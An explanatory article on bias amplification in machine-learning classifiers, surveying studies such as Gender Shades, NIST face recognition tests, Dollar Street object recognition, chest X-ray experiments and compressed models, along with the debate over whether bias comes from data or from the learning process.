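# How classifiers amplify bias in their training data, and the case for training on representative populations

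## What a classifier learns from its training data, and the ways bias enters

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a set of categories. Banks use classifiers to sort loan applicants into those likely to repay and those likely to default, and photo software uses them to recognise what the people in a picture are doing. Developers usually collect examples already labelled with their categories and use an algorithm to find a rule that fits them, rather than writing the rule by hand. If the examples are skewed, say because most of the people cooking in them are women, the fitted rule usually carries the skew into its predictions. Sometimes the predictions are more skewed than the examples were, which researchers call bias amplification. They disagree about what causes it and how much of it would disappear if developers trained on data from everyone a model will serve.

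### From examples to predictions

An example from the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) shows most of how a classifier learns. The classifier predicts from a student's average homework grade whether the student will pass the final exam. The labelled examples are last year's students, each with a grade (the input) and a record of pass or fail (the label). The simplest kind of rule predicts a pass above some cut-off grade and a fail below it. An algorithm tries several cut-offs on last year's students and counts the mistakes. If a cut-off of 50 gets 12 students in 100 wrong and a cut-off of 55 gets 9 wrong, the algorithm keeps 55.

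Average-error training generalises this selection by choosing, from all the candidate rules, the one with the lowest average error on the training examples. For n examples with inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ, the algorithm looks for the rule h that minimises (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ), where the loss ℓ is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, or a smoother measure of how far off the answer was. Textbooks such as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) call this empirical risk minimisation. An image classifier works from thousands of pixels instead of one grade and has far too many candidate rules to try one by one, so the algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers in small steps that reduce the average error.

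A classifier's average error is the sum of each group's error multiplied by that group's share of the examples. A group is a part of the population defined by an attribute such as sex, skin tone, age, language or region, and the allocation of a training set is the share that comes from each group. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) express average error this way in *BRIDGE the Gap*, which studies automated scoring of eighth-graders' written answers in the California Science Test. Students still learning English wrote about 14% of the answers, and their high-scoring answers made up less than 1% of the total. A model could get half of those high-scoring answers wrong and its average error would rise by less than half a percentage point.

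Most classifiers produce a score, often an estimate of the probability that the answer is yes, and output a yes when the score is above a decision threshold. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, explains that one half is a common threshold because it gives the fewest errors when the score is the true probability and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. They seldom are. In an example of Seldin's, a false alarm to the fire brigade costs 2,000 kroner and a missed fire costs a house worth 3,000,000, so the sensible threshold for an alarm is a probability of roughly 1 in 1,500. The threshold also affects how often each group gets a yes. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found that resetting one threshold removed nearly all the amplification that an earlier study had measured in an image model.

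A low error on the training examples is poor evidence that a rule will work on new cases. Seldin compares candidate rules to archers who each get one trial shot before a competition. With enough bad archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be selected. Developers therefore fit the model on a training set, compare versions and choose thresholds on a separate validation set, and keep a third set, the test set, for one final measurement.

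The value of that measurement depends on who is in the test set. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, point out that the people in the development data may not match the population served, meaning all the people or cases on which the model will run once deployed. A test set from the same collection as the training set will usually lack the same people, so a good result on it gives no information about them. Small numbers cause a similar problem. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) describes a classifier that is right on 17 of 18 held-out cases, an accuracy of 94.4%, when only one of the 18 is a positive. That accuracy gives almost no information about how well the classifier finds positives. In the California data, a typical smaller test question had about 200 answers from English learners, and for most such questions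 ten or fewer of these earned the top score. Wang and colleagues note that about three of those top-scoring answers would remain for testing after the usual split.

### Three faults in the data

Suresh and Guttag argue that "biased data", a common explanation for why a model treats groups differently, covers too many separate problems to point to a remedy. In their hypothetical example, an engineer finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women than on men. She adds pictures of women until there are as many as there are of men, and the detector improves. Her colleague is training a model on human ratings of job candidates, and it seldom predicts that a woman is suitable. He also adds many more women to his data, but the model's predictions don't change.

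The smile detector had too few examples of a group, a common fault in image collections. Suresh and Guttag report that about 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard set of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. They also report that a classifier trained on ImageNet was worse at recognising a "bridegroom" in pictures from Pakistan or India than in Western ones. The shortage can arise without anyone choosing it. A smartphone app gathers little data from people who don't own a smartphone, and data that fits Boston may not fit Indianapolis. Sampling a population faithfully doesn't always fix the shortage, because a group that makes up 5% of the population will make up about 5% of the sample, and that may be too little to learn from. "Representative data" is therefore hard to define. Everyone can agree that it means data whose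 make-up suits the population served, but people dispute whether that requires shares in proportion to the population, equal shares, or simply enough examples of everyone.

A dataset can hold plenty of examples from every group and still contain a statistical link, or association, between a group and a label that is stronger than it should be. *No Training Wheels* (Gupta, Sethi and Sethi, 2025) mentions hair-colour datasets in which blond women are over-represented. A classifier trained on such data may do well on average but fail on atypical cases, such as blond men. Some associations are stronger in the data than in the population because of how the data was collected. Others are accurate. In 2018 women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies, and a perfect sample of those chief executives would contain the same 5%. Whether an image search for "CEO" should return that proportion depends on what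 the search is for, so it can't be decided from the data alone.

A model can still learn an association with a group after the group label is removed from the data, because other features can reveal the group. The chapter *Classification* gives the example of browsing histories. A visit to one website may be only slightly more common among women, but many such differences together identify a person's gender fairly well. In photographs, the cues are in the image itself. Researchers use group labels to look for these associations, but Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024) caution in *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* that the labels in image datasets mostly record how an annotator perceived a stranger.

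The job-candidate model's labels were faulty. They recorded what human raters thought of each candidate, but the engineer wanted to know who was qualified. A label that records a substitute for the quantity of interest is called a proxy label. Arrests are often used as a proxy for crimes, and painkiller prescriptions as a proxy for patients' pain. If raters undervalue women, collecting more of their ratings will not correct the bias. The *Introduction* to the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan singles out this fault because a bias in the target is certain to bias the predictions, whereas a bias in another recorded attribute may not. Held-out testing offers little protection, because the test labels usually come from the same raters or arrest records, and a model that reproduces their errors will look accurate.

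### What the model can add

All three faults are present before training begins. A model can also add bias of its own, as an example adapted from Wang and Russakovsky illustrates. A classifier has to decide whether the person in each of 80 photographs, 40 of women and 40 of men, is painting. Thirty of the women and 10 of the men are. The base rate of painting, or how often the label occurs, is 50% overall, 75% among women and 25% among men. A model that matches the data will predict painting at those same rates for women and men.

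Now take a rule that ignores everything in the picture except gender. It answers "painting" for every woman and "not painting" for every man.

| | Images | Painting, in the data | Painting, by the gender-only rule | Images the rule gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 40 | 75% | 100% | 30 |
| Men | 40 | 25% | 0% | 30 |

The rule is right on 60 of the 80 images, or 75%. If gender were the only usable information, no other rule would do better. For example, a rule that matched the rates in the data by answering "painting" for a random three-quarters of the women and a quarter of the men would be right on only 50 images on average. But the first rule doubles the difference between how often women and men are labeled "painting", from 50 percentage points in the data to 100 in its predictions.

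This is bias amplification, in which a model's predictions link a group and a label more strongly than its training data does. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a model making certain predictions more often for some groups than the training statistics would suggest. Real cases tend to be much milder than the gender-only rule. When humans scored the California science answers, English learners earned the top score less often than other students. Wang and colleagues found that the automated scorer widened this gap on all five questions they tested, by 3.4% to 9.0% of its original size, or about one percentage point.

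Comparing error rates alone can miss the problem. A performance gap is the difference in a model's error rate between groups. The gender-only rule has none, since it is wrong on 10 women and 10 men, so it would pass an audit that compared only accuracy. But it wrongly classifies those women as painting and those men as not painting.

Performance gaps can also grow in training. Suppose that a model trained only on group A makes errors on 5% of cases, and another trained only on group B makes errors on 10%. If a single model trained on both groups has error rates of 5% and 14%, the gap has grown from 5 points to 9. Gap amplification occurs when one model trained on all groups has a larger performance gap than separate models trained on each. Bell and Sagun (2022) introduced this comparison in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, under the name "difficulty amplification".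 Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) call it "bias amplification" in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, so definitions in this literature need to be read with care. Bias amplification in the painting sense strengthens an association already in the data, whereas gap amplification can occur without one. Bell and Sagun observed gap amplification in a model that estimated age from photographs of faces, trained on the same number of images and the same spread of ages for every racial group. Gaps mostly widened to the disadvantage of people whom annotators had marked as Black, while gaps in comparisons with people marked as white were narrower than under separate training.

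A classifier can be biased without amplifying bias. If it gets every label right, it has no bias amplification, so a model that predicts arrests perfectly will reproduce any unfairness in who gets arrested. Wang and Russakovsky checked this on COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Amplification was close to zero at almost every threshold, but at every realistic threshold the two racial groups they compared differed widely in how often people who did not reoffend had received a high-risk score. Measured amplification also depends on the baseline. When the same researchers had a language model fill in pronouns and occupations in sentences, its answers amplified bias relative to an even split between "he" and "she" but not relative to United States employment statistics.

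A model's outputs can also influence the data on which it or a later model trains, a process called a feedback loop. The *Introduction* describes how published house price estimates could create one. A low estimate would put buyers off, the house would sell for less, and the sale would enter the records as evidence that the estimate was right. Wang and colleagues suggest that low automated scores could discourage English learners, making their good answers even rarer, but did not test this.

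There are four views on how to address these problems. The first is that developers should train on data that represents the full population a model will serve, because a model cannot learn patterns that its examples lack. The second is that developers should focus on the learning process and measure and correct what training adds, because a model trained on balanced data can still widen gaps. The third is that the main fault lies in the records, so the labels and the record-keeping have to change, since collecting more of the same records only repeats an unequal history. Fourth, some critics do not assume that inclusion in a dataset is a benefit, because gathering data on people and sorting them into groups can itself harm them.

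## The view that training data must represent everyone a model will serve

*When Bias Emerges*, an introduction to algorithmic bias from Critical Race Digital Studies, argues that a model will do badly for groups in the population it serves if they were missing from its training data. Facial recognition systems that fail on dark-skinned women do so partly because their developers trained them on too few images of dark-skinned women.

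People can hold this view without thinking that representative data would cure every bias. The Economist's *Demographic skews in training data create algorithmic errors* (2021) accepts that such data would still reflect imbalances that exist in the world, such as the high number of dark-skinned basketball players, but criticises developers for neglecting one of the easier fixes. In the two largest public image archives, ImageNet and Google Open Images, only 30–40% of the photos were of women, and annotators had listed only 5% of skin colours as dark.

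### Why a model fails the people its data left out

The argument starts with the fact that a classifier gives an answer even for inputs unlike any in its training data, though training never tested it on such inputs. For example, a model that has learned to recognise weddings from white dresses has learned little that would help it recognise a wedding where the bride wears red. A test set drawn from the same collection as the training data is unlikely to reveal the problem.

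A group that is present but rare in the training data has a different problem, because training minimizes average error. Suppose that 5% of the examples come from a minority and that the algorithm must choose between two rules. Rule A gets 10% of the majority and 40% of the minority wrong. Rule B gets 11% of the majority and 25% of the minority wrong. Many people would prefer B, since it makes 15 fewer errors per 100 minority cases and one more per 100 majority cases. But A has the lower average error, 11.5% against 11.7%, so the algorithm chooses A. It would choose B only if more than one in 16 examples came from the minority.

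This conflict arises only when no available rule suits both groups. A large model can often fit both, and then the minority suffers mainly because the model has too few examples to learn that group's patterns. *Patient-Conditioned Adaptive Offsets for Reliable Diagnosis across Subgroups* (2026) describes the conflict in medicine. Developers usually fit a single model to pooled data from all patients, as if disease looked the same in everyone, which dilutes the patterns specific to one population.

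A high overall score can hide poor performance on groups that are rare in the test data. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of celebrity photographs that was long the standard test for face recognition, was by one estimate 77.5% male and 83.5% white. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) notes that the developers of one system reported 97.35% accuracy on it without breaking the result down by race or gender. If white faces made up 83.5% of the test cases, a system could reach that score by making no errors on them and getting about one in six of the others wrong.

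The same thing happens in hospitals. *KAISEN* (2026), which presents a tool for auditing clinical models, cites work by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues in which models missed illnesses most often in patients who belonged to more than one minority group. This was true even when a model's overall score was above 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

People are rarely missing from a dataset at random. Critical Race Digital Studies connects the shortage of Black women in face collections with their scarcity in films and advertising and with the narrow range of cosmetics made for them. *Bessere Daten, besserer Dialog*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, notes that medical research still relies mainly on data from men and that women often wait years for a correct diagnosis. A model trained on such data would add its own errors to a service that was already worse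 for the people the data leaves out.

Exclusion can also perpetuate itself, because researchers have assembled most large face collections with software that finds faces in photographs, and any face the software misses is left out. People who are rare in the data can still be subject to the system. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation of 100 American police departments which found that African Americans were more likely than others to be stopped and to be subjected to face recognition searches.

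On this view, developers should find out who is missing and collect data from them. How much they need from each group depends on the task. For face recognition, The Economist says the data should include enough cases from each group to learn from. For forecasts, such as which job applicants will succeed, it says groups should appear in the same proportions as in the population. A dataset can meet one of these standards and fail the other.

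### The Gender Shades audit

The best-known evidence for this view began as Joy Buolamwini's master's thesis at MIT, which grew out of her own trouble with face detection software, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. In April and May 2017, she and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that labelled photographs of faces as male or female. The products were made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

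Existing test sets contained too few dark-skinned women to show how well the products worked on them. Dark-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a benchmark that the US government had designed to be geographically diverse. Buolamwini and Gebru built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their range of skin tones and because women held a large share of the seats. A dermatologist placed each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types, and the researchers counted the first three as lighter and the other three as darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set.

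The table gives the percentage of faces that each product labelled wrongly.

| | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Darker-skinned women accounted for more than 60% of each product's mistakes. A product's overall error rate depends heavily on who is in the test. IBM's product misclassified 12.1% of the parliamentarians. If the test had used the mix of people in IJB-A, with the same error rate for each group, the overall error would have been about 5%.

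Differences in the photographs were one possible explanation. Portraits from the European parliaments tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than those from the African parliaments, which included most of the darker-skinned people. So Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were consistently good and the members of parliament had a wide range of skin tones. The pattern remained. Microsoft's product made no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women but mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women.

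The audit could not establish that a shortage of data caused the gap, because none of the companies disclosed its training data. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that skin colour may not fully explain the gap, since darker skin may correlate with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were also rare in the training data. That would still be a problem of representation, but adding dark-skinned faces without regard to those features might not solve it.

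Face++ classified darker-skinned men slightly more accurately than lighter-skinned men, so a general shortage of dark-skinned faces can't fully explain its errors. It seems to have been biased towards labelling darker faces "male". Too few dark-skinned women in the training data could cause that bias, but so could a badly placed decision threshold. Buolamwini and Gebru criticise all three companies for setting thresholds that customers couldn't change, which also meant that auditors couldn't tell the two explanations apart.

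### What the companies changed

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, depending on the company. The gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups had shrunk from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++. IBM's was still 16.7 points, down from 34.4.

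With these improvements, overall error fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points, and error rates for lighter-skinned men, whom the products already served well, stayed the same or fell slightly. The gaps of 2017 were therefore not a limit of the technology, and the companies could have closed much of them earlier.

Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's product mislabelled 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%. This suggests that being named put pressure on the three named companies. But nobody measured Amazon's or Kairos's products in 2017, so they may have been improving too.

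The follow-up is weaker evidence about training data than it is often taken to be. Microsoft wrote that it had changed its training data, but it had also changed its testing practices, and a new version of a product can differ in many other ways. No company released a version in which only the training data had changed. The researchers had not given the test set to any company, which makes it less likely that the products had been trained on it, although the portraits were on public websites.

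### Face recognition and where its developers work

Labelling a face as male or female is a narrower task than face recognition, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measured demographic differences in face recognition on a much larger scale. Its 2019 report, by Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka, covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers and about 18 million photographs of 8 million people.

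The largest differences were in false positives, where an algorithm mistakes two different people for the same person. In one-to-one matching, the kind that unlocks a phone or checks a passport, many algorithms made this mistake 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. A false positive at a passport gate lets in an impostor, and one in a police search can make an innocent person a suspect.

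Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no such dramatic difference between Asian and white faces. In 2011, Phillips and colleagues had similarly found that Western and Asian face recognition systems each tended to do better on their own populations. Buolamwini and Gebru cite this result, and they included Face++ in their audit partly to see whether it held for gender classification.

This is close to what the argument for representation predicts if developers in Asia train on more Asian faces, which seems plausible. It also counts against the idea that some groups' faces are inherently harder to tell apart. But NIST tested finished algorithms without seeing their training data, and did not investigate causes. A developer in China or Japan would probably also test a product on local faces before selling it and set the threshold accordingly. Either step could reduce false positives without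 changing the training data.

### Weddings and soap

Studies of image recognition across countries give more direct evidence about the cause, because researchers can inspect the public collections on which many models train. Shankar, Halpern and colleagues estimated in *No Classification without Representation* (2017) where the pictures in ImageNet and Open Images came from. They could locate about 2 million of the 9 million images in Open Images. More than 32% of those came from the United States and 60% from six countries in North America and Europe, compared with 1% from China and 2% from India. ImageNet was at least as lopsided, although the creators of both collections had tried to make them diverse.

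The researchers then asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find pictures from their own communities on the web that matched certain labels. They ran two ready-made models on these pictures, one trained on each collection. Both models had the difficulty with Indian bridegrooms that Suresh and Guttag report, and the ImageNet model often labelled the men "chain mail", a kind of armour. Pictures of bridegrooms from Ethiopia also got lower and less consistent scores than American ones. For some other labels, the scores were similar across countries.

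Two models trained on different collections failed in the same way, which suggests that neither collection was unusual. But both had few Indian pictures, so the comparison can't separate that shortage from other causes. Unfamiliar clothes may not fully explain the errors. In every case that Shankar and colleagues inspected, the ImageNet model had relied most on the man's face, even though most of the wrong labels were names of clothing. The test pictures came from web searches that themselves use image classifiers. Such searches probably miss the pictures that classifiers find hardest, so the real gap is probably wider.

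In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) used photographs of 117 kinds of household object to test five commercial services and one model trained on public data. They took the photographs from Dollar Street rather than from web searches. For that collection, photographers visited 264 homes in 54 countries and recorded each household's income. Each system gave its five best guesses for a photograph, and human annotators judged whether any was right.

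All six systems did worse on objects from poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households living on less than $50 a month than for those on more than $3,500. It was also about 15 percentage points lower for photographs from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for those from the United States. Every system labeled a photograph of soap in a Nepalese home as food. For soap in a British home, several systems at least named a sink or a soap dispenser.

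DeVries and colleagues suggest two causes in the training data. Most image collections contain few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia, which have a large share of the world's people. Their creators also usually searched the web for pictures tagged with words from a list of English words. These searches would miss a photograph tagged in Hindi or an object with no English name. The researchers propose sampling more evenly across regions and training in several languages, but they doubt that this would be enough. They think models that work for everyone will probably also need training methods that can learn a new kind of object from a few examples.

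Part of the measured gap may come from the test's labels. In Dollar Street, a straw mat can be labelled "bed" because the family sleeps on it, and "refrigerator" can mean a pot used to keep food cool. A system that answers "mat" is correct but may be marked wrong, and this will happen more often for poorer homes. To address this, *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) relabels the collection with each object's name and function. DeVries and colleagues used only annotators living in the United States to judge the systems' guesses, but they thought this had very little effect.

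Objects in poorer homes may also be harder to recognise for reasons other than rarity. For *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), annotators compared each of about 14,000 Dollar Street photographs with three typical pictures of the same object and noted differences such as pose, size or a blocked view. More pictures from a region will help a model recognise an unfamiliar style of stove, but they may help less with a stove that is half hidden.

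### An experiment with chest X-rays

In 2020 Agostina Larrazabal and colleagues retrained models on different data to see whether the gap between women and men would close, which none of the studies discussed so far did. They used two public collections of chest X-rays and three neural network designs. They trained models on sets that were 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% women, and tested each model separately on women and on men.

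The models did consistently worse on patients of whichever sex was absent or underrepresented in training. Even when a sex made up a quarter of the training images, average performance on its patients was significantly lower than with an even split.

This is stronger evidence than an audit because the researchers controlled the training data. It shows that a shortage of examples can cause a performance gap, but not that a shortage caused the gaps in the IBM or Face++ classifiers, or that equal numbers would remove a gap that has other sources. Women and men are also about equally common among patients, so an even split is easy to obtain and matches the population. For a group that makes up 2% of patients, equal numbers would require a deliberate search for more of them, and researchers would need controlled tests on other groups to learn what that would achieve.

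### Medical AI in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work on representation concerns medicine. *Bias and Fairness in Medical Imaging* (Petersen, Dawood and López-Pérez, 2025), a tutorial for researchers, reports that studies have found bias in every area of medical image analysis, including MRI, CT and skin images. Most of the literature is about chest X-rays, and most of it compares patients by sex or race and sometimes by age. Other characteristics have received much less attention.

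Buyers of these products struggle to find out whether a model works for their patients. In June 2026, Shannon Walston and colleagues published a review of the evidence on how commercial radiology AI performs in different demographic groups. In an announcement by Osaka Metropolitan University, Walston called the problem systemic and asked for more thorough reporting and for validation of the products on sale. Without results for each group, a hospital, like an IBM customer in 2017, has only an overall score and cannot tell which people it describes.

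Some groups have responded by collecting the missing data or by building tools for underrepresented patients from the start. King's Health Partners (2026) warns that AI could give people with darker skin less reliable diagnoses. Researchers at King's College London are working with partners in several African countries on a smartphone app to help front-line health workers in sub-Saharan Africa diagnose neglected tropical skin diseases. A dataset of mostly light-skinned European patients would be of little use for such a tool, however large it was.

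Other findings suggest that scarcity is one of several causes. *One Size Fits None* (2025), a study of medical prediction from several kinds of patient data, notes that label errors and skewed sampling both worsen mistakes for particular groups in models built on health records. A 2024 study in *Nature Medicine*, reported by the trade magazine Lab Manager, linked performance gaps to the models' ability to work out a patient's race, sex or age from a medical image. If a model uses such cues as a shortcut to the diagnosis, training it on more images with the same cues may not stop it. Retraining made the models fairer, but the improvement was greatest when the researchers tested them on the same types of patients as in training. This supports the argument for representation, because it suggests that correcting bias also depends on which patients are in the training data.

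Test data can mislead as well. The radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope lists among the limits of a recent study of sex disparities in pneumonia-detecting AI that the researchers used a single public US dataset and set the share of pneumonia cases at 50%. Far fewer than half of chest X-ray patients in an ordinary hospital have pneumonia, so a larger share of the AI's positive results there would be false alarms. The gap between the sexes may also be larger or smaller in practice than in the study.

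It is also unclear which groups a dataset should represent. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) examined a model that detects an enlarged heart, using 223,228 chest X-rays. Accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded information, such as patient demographics. The researchers then used an algorithm to group images that a model represented similarly, without using those records, and accuracy ranged from 61% to 90%. Some of the wider range may come from the method, because an algorithm that chooses its own groups tends to find more extreme ones than a fixed list provides. But the researchers could often interpret the groups, partly by who the patients were and partly by how the hospital had taken the image. A developer who balanced the training data by sex, age and race could therefore still have too few of the images on which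 the model does worst.

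## The view that the learning process adds bias of its own

A developer with a finished dataset still has to choose the model's size, the quantity it optimises, the length of training and the score needed for a positive prediction. On the second view, these choices affect groups differently, so two models trained on identical data can be biased to different degrees. Sara Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*, complains that many fellow researchers still believe a model only reflects the bias in its dataset.

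This view combines two claims: that design choices can shift errors from one group to another, and that models can amplify bias in their training data. Researchers can test the first by training two models on the same data and comparing them. Testing the second requires comparing a model's predictions with its training data, which is easy to get wrong.

### Why design choices matter

Hooker begins with the practical limits of fixing the data. To rebalance a dataset, a developer has to know in advance which attribute is causing the bias, and needs labels for that attribute and for every other feature that could stand in for it. Large collections of images or text seldom have these labels. Labels for race and gender are often incomplete because datasets use inconsistent categories and many people find it intrusive to be asked. If the data can't be fully repaired, the harm depends on both the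 data and the model, and changing the model may be easier.

Hooker argues that design matters because it affects how accurate a model is on rare cases. Most real datasets have a few common features and a long tail of rare ones, and the groups that anti-discrimination law protects are often in the tail. Training optimizes average accuracy, so when a developer limits a model, it tends to keep its accuracy on common cases and lose it on rare ones. She compares this to building a house from a fixed supply of bricks, where a bigger living room means smaller rooms elsewhere.

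One of her examples is differential privacy, a set of techniques that limit each training example's influence and add random noise so that a model doesn't reveal individual examples. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that differential privacy reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English. Stopping training early can also reduce accuracy more on rare and difficult examples, because models tend to learn those late.

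Hooker worries that people who design and train models will treat bias as somebody else's problem if they think it comes only from the dataset. She still wants developers to take care with their data.

### Evidence from compressed models

Hooker's own experiments concern compression, which makes a model small enough to run on a phone. Pruning deletes most of a model's weights, its internal numbers, and quantisation stores them less precisely. Both usually reduce overall accuracy only slightly. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2020), Hooker, Courville and colleagues found that the loss is concentrated in a small subset of examples.

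*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) looked at how compression affects women and men, and younger and older people. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond women make up 14% of the training images and blond men 0.85%. They trained 30 models at each level of compression because a single pair might differ by luck. Pruning 95% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%. The table shows how the errors changed, averaged over ten models.

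| | Error rate before pruning | Relative increase after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Men wrongly labelled blond | 0.93% | 49.5% |
| Women wrongly labelled blond | 4.12% | 6.3% |
| Blond men missed | 62.65% | 8.4% |
| Blond women missed | 19.09% | 40.3% |
| All errors on men | 2.37% | 24.5% |
| All errors on women | 7.15% | 24.7% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasise the first two rows. Pruning raised the false positive rate by half for men and hardly at all for women, and it doubled the rate for older men. But the next two rows show the opposite pattern, and total errors rose by about a quarter for both sexes. Also, the rare group is blond men, and the men in the first row don't have blond hair. The unpruned models already missed 63% of blond men, which left less room for pruning to make things worse, and pruning raised the figure to about 68%.

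These error rates show that pruning redistributes mistakes, but they don't clearly show that the rarest group suffers most. A second analysis supports that claim better. Hooker and colleagues picked out the photographs on which pruned and unpruned models tended to disagree, and found that people with attributes rare in the training data were over-represented among them. Even the unpruned models got only about half of these photographs right. The researchers suggest that auditors could start with such photographs, since finding them requires no labels for race, sex or age.

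Because the pruned and unpruned models were trained on the same data, the additional errors must come from pruning. But the experiment doesn't test for bias amplification, because it compares the models with each other rather than with the training data.

### The dispute between LeCun and Gebru

In June 2020 an argument on Twitter about PULSE brought this disagreement to a wide audience. PULSE is a model that takes a blurry photograph and generates a sharp face that would match the photograph if blurred again. Given a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, it generated a white man's face. Synced (2020) traces the argument to a tweet by Brad Wyble, a professor at Penn State University, who saw the result as a warning about bias in AI.

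Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied that machine learning systems are biased when their data is biased. He wrote that PULSE made everyone look white because its network was trained mainly on photographs of white people, and that the same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team and had co-written *Gender Shades*, objected that "you can't just reduce harms to dataset bias". She added that researchers from marginalised groups had long said so and that their colleagues did not listen.

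The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, collected the exchange that followed. LeCun said he had never meant that data was the only cause of bias, and he listed others, including the model's architecture, its objective and how people deploy it. But he thought data was the main cause in modern systems. He argued that older systems relied on features that engineers designed by hand, which built in the engineers' assumptions, whereas a neural network learns its features from raw pixels. Choosing one type of network over another, he said, would not in itself favour any group of people. He thought the most efficient remedy was to show the network each category equally often during training.

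Gebru's objection extended beyond algorithms. VentureBeat reports that she had recently said in a tutorial that fairness is about society as well as datasets and mathematics, and that engineers can't shy away from that. Other researchers made more technical objections. Alex Rubinsteyn pointed out that equalising the categories is itself an algorithmic choice. Charles Isbell argued that blaming the data lets designers avoid examining their own assumptions. Yoav Goldberg wrote that studies had repeatedly found systems amplifying small biases in their data.

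LeCun had good evidence for his claim about PULSE. *Image Resolution in Black and White*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model's creators also blamed unbalanced data. When they retrained it on more diverse data, its accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79% to 90%.

Yet the data alone doesn't explain why the model in LeCun's first tweet makes everyone white when only most of the people in its dataset are. Many faces fit the same blurry picture. If 70% of them are white, a model that always returns the most probable type of face will return a white one every time, much as the gender-only rule labelled every woman as painting. Training on data from Senegal would change which group benefits, but the model would still always return the most probable type.

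The dispute was partly about tone. LeCun ended a 17-tweet thread by asking for an unemotional discussion. Critics found it condescending of him to lecture Gebru, an expert, on her own subject, while his defenders thought he was arguing in good faith. Gebru ended the exchange, and LeCun later announced he was leaving Twitter.

### Cooking and the first measure of amplification

Much of the research on amplification goes back to *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which used two collections of photographs. In imSitu, each picture is labelled with an activity, such as cooking, and with who or what plays each part in it. The researchers dropped activities that don't centre on people, which left 212 verbs and about 60,000 pictures. The other collection, COCO, has labels for everyday objects but not for gender, so the researchers inferred gender from the words "man" and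 "woman" in each picture's five captions. They kept 66 kinds of object that often appeared with people.

Their models predicted a person's gender together with the activity or the objects, and scored how well each combination fitted. This can help when part of a picture is unclear. If someone is cooking, for example, a blurred object in their hand may well be a spatula. But when the person is hard to make out, the same scoring lets a stove in the picture influence the predicted gender.

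To measure the link between an activity o and a gender g, the researchers defined a bias score:

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

Here c(o, g) is the number of pictures in which o and g occur together, and the sum runs over both genders. The score is one gender's share of the pictures of that activity. In the imSitu training data, 33% of the people cooking were men, so cooking had a score of 0.33 for men and 0.67 for women. In the model's predictions for new pictures, the men's share fell to 16%.

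The paper's abstract reports this result as the gap between the women's and men's shares, and readers often misquote it. It states that cooking is "over 33%" more likely to involve women than men in the training data and that the model increases this disparity to 68%. The training data has 67% women and 33% men, a gap of 34 percentage points, and the model's predictions have 84% and 16%, a gap of 68.

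Both collections were skewed before training. Nearly half of the imSitu verbs had a score of at least 0.7 for one gender. In COCO, men were the majority for 86.6% of the objects.

Zhao and colleagues then defined mean amplification. For each activity or object, take the gender with more than half of the training pictures, and subtract its training score from its score in the predictions. The mean of these differences is

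(1/|O|) Σ [b̃(o, g) − b*(o, g)],

where b* is the training score, b̃ is the score in the predictions and |O| is the number of activities or objects. On the pictures they used for development, the mean was 0.050 for imSitu, or five percentage points. For COCO, the text of the paper gives 0.036 and a table gives 0.032.

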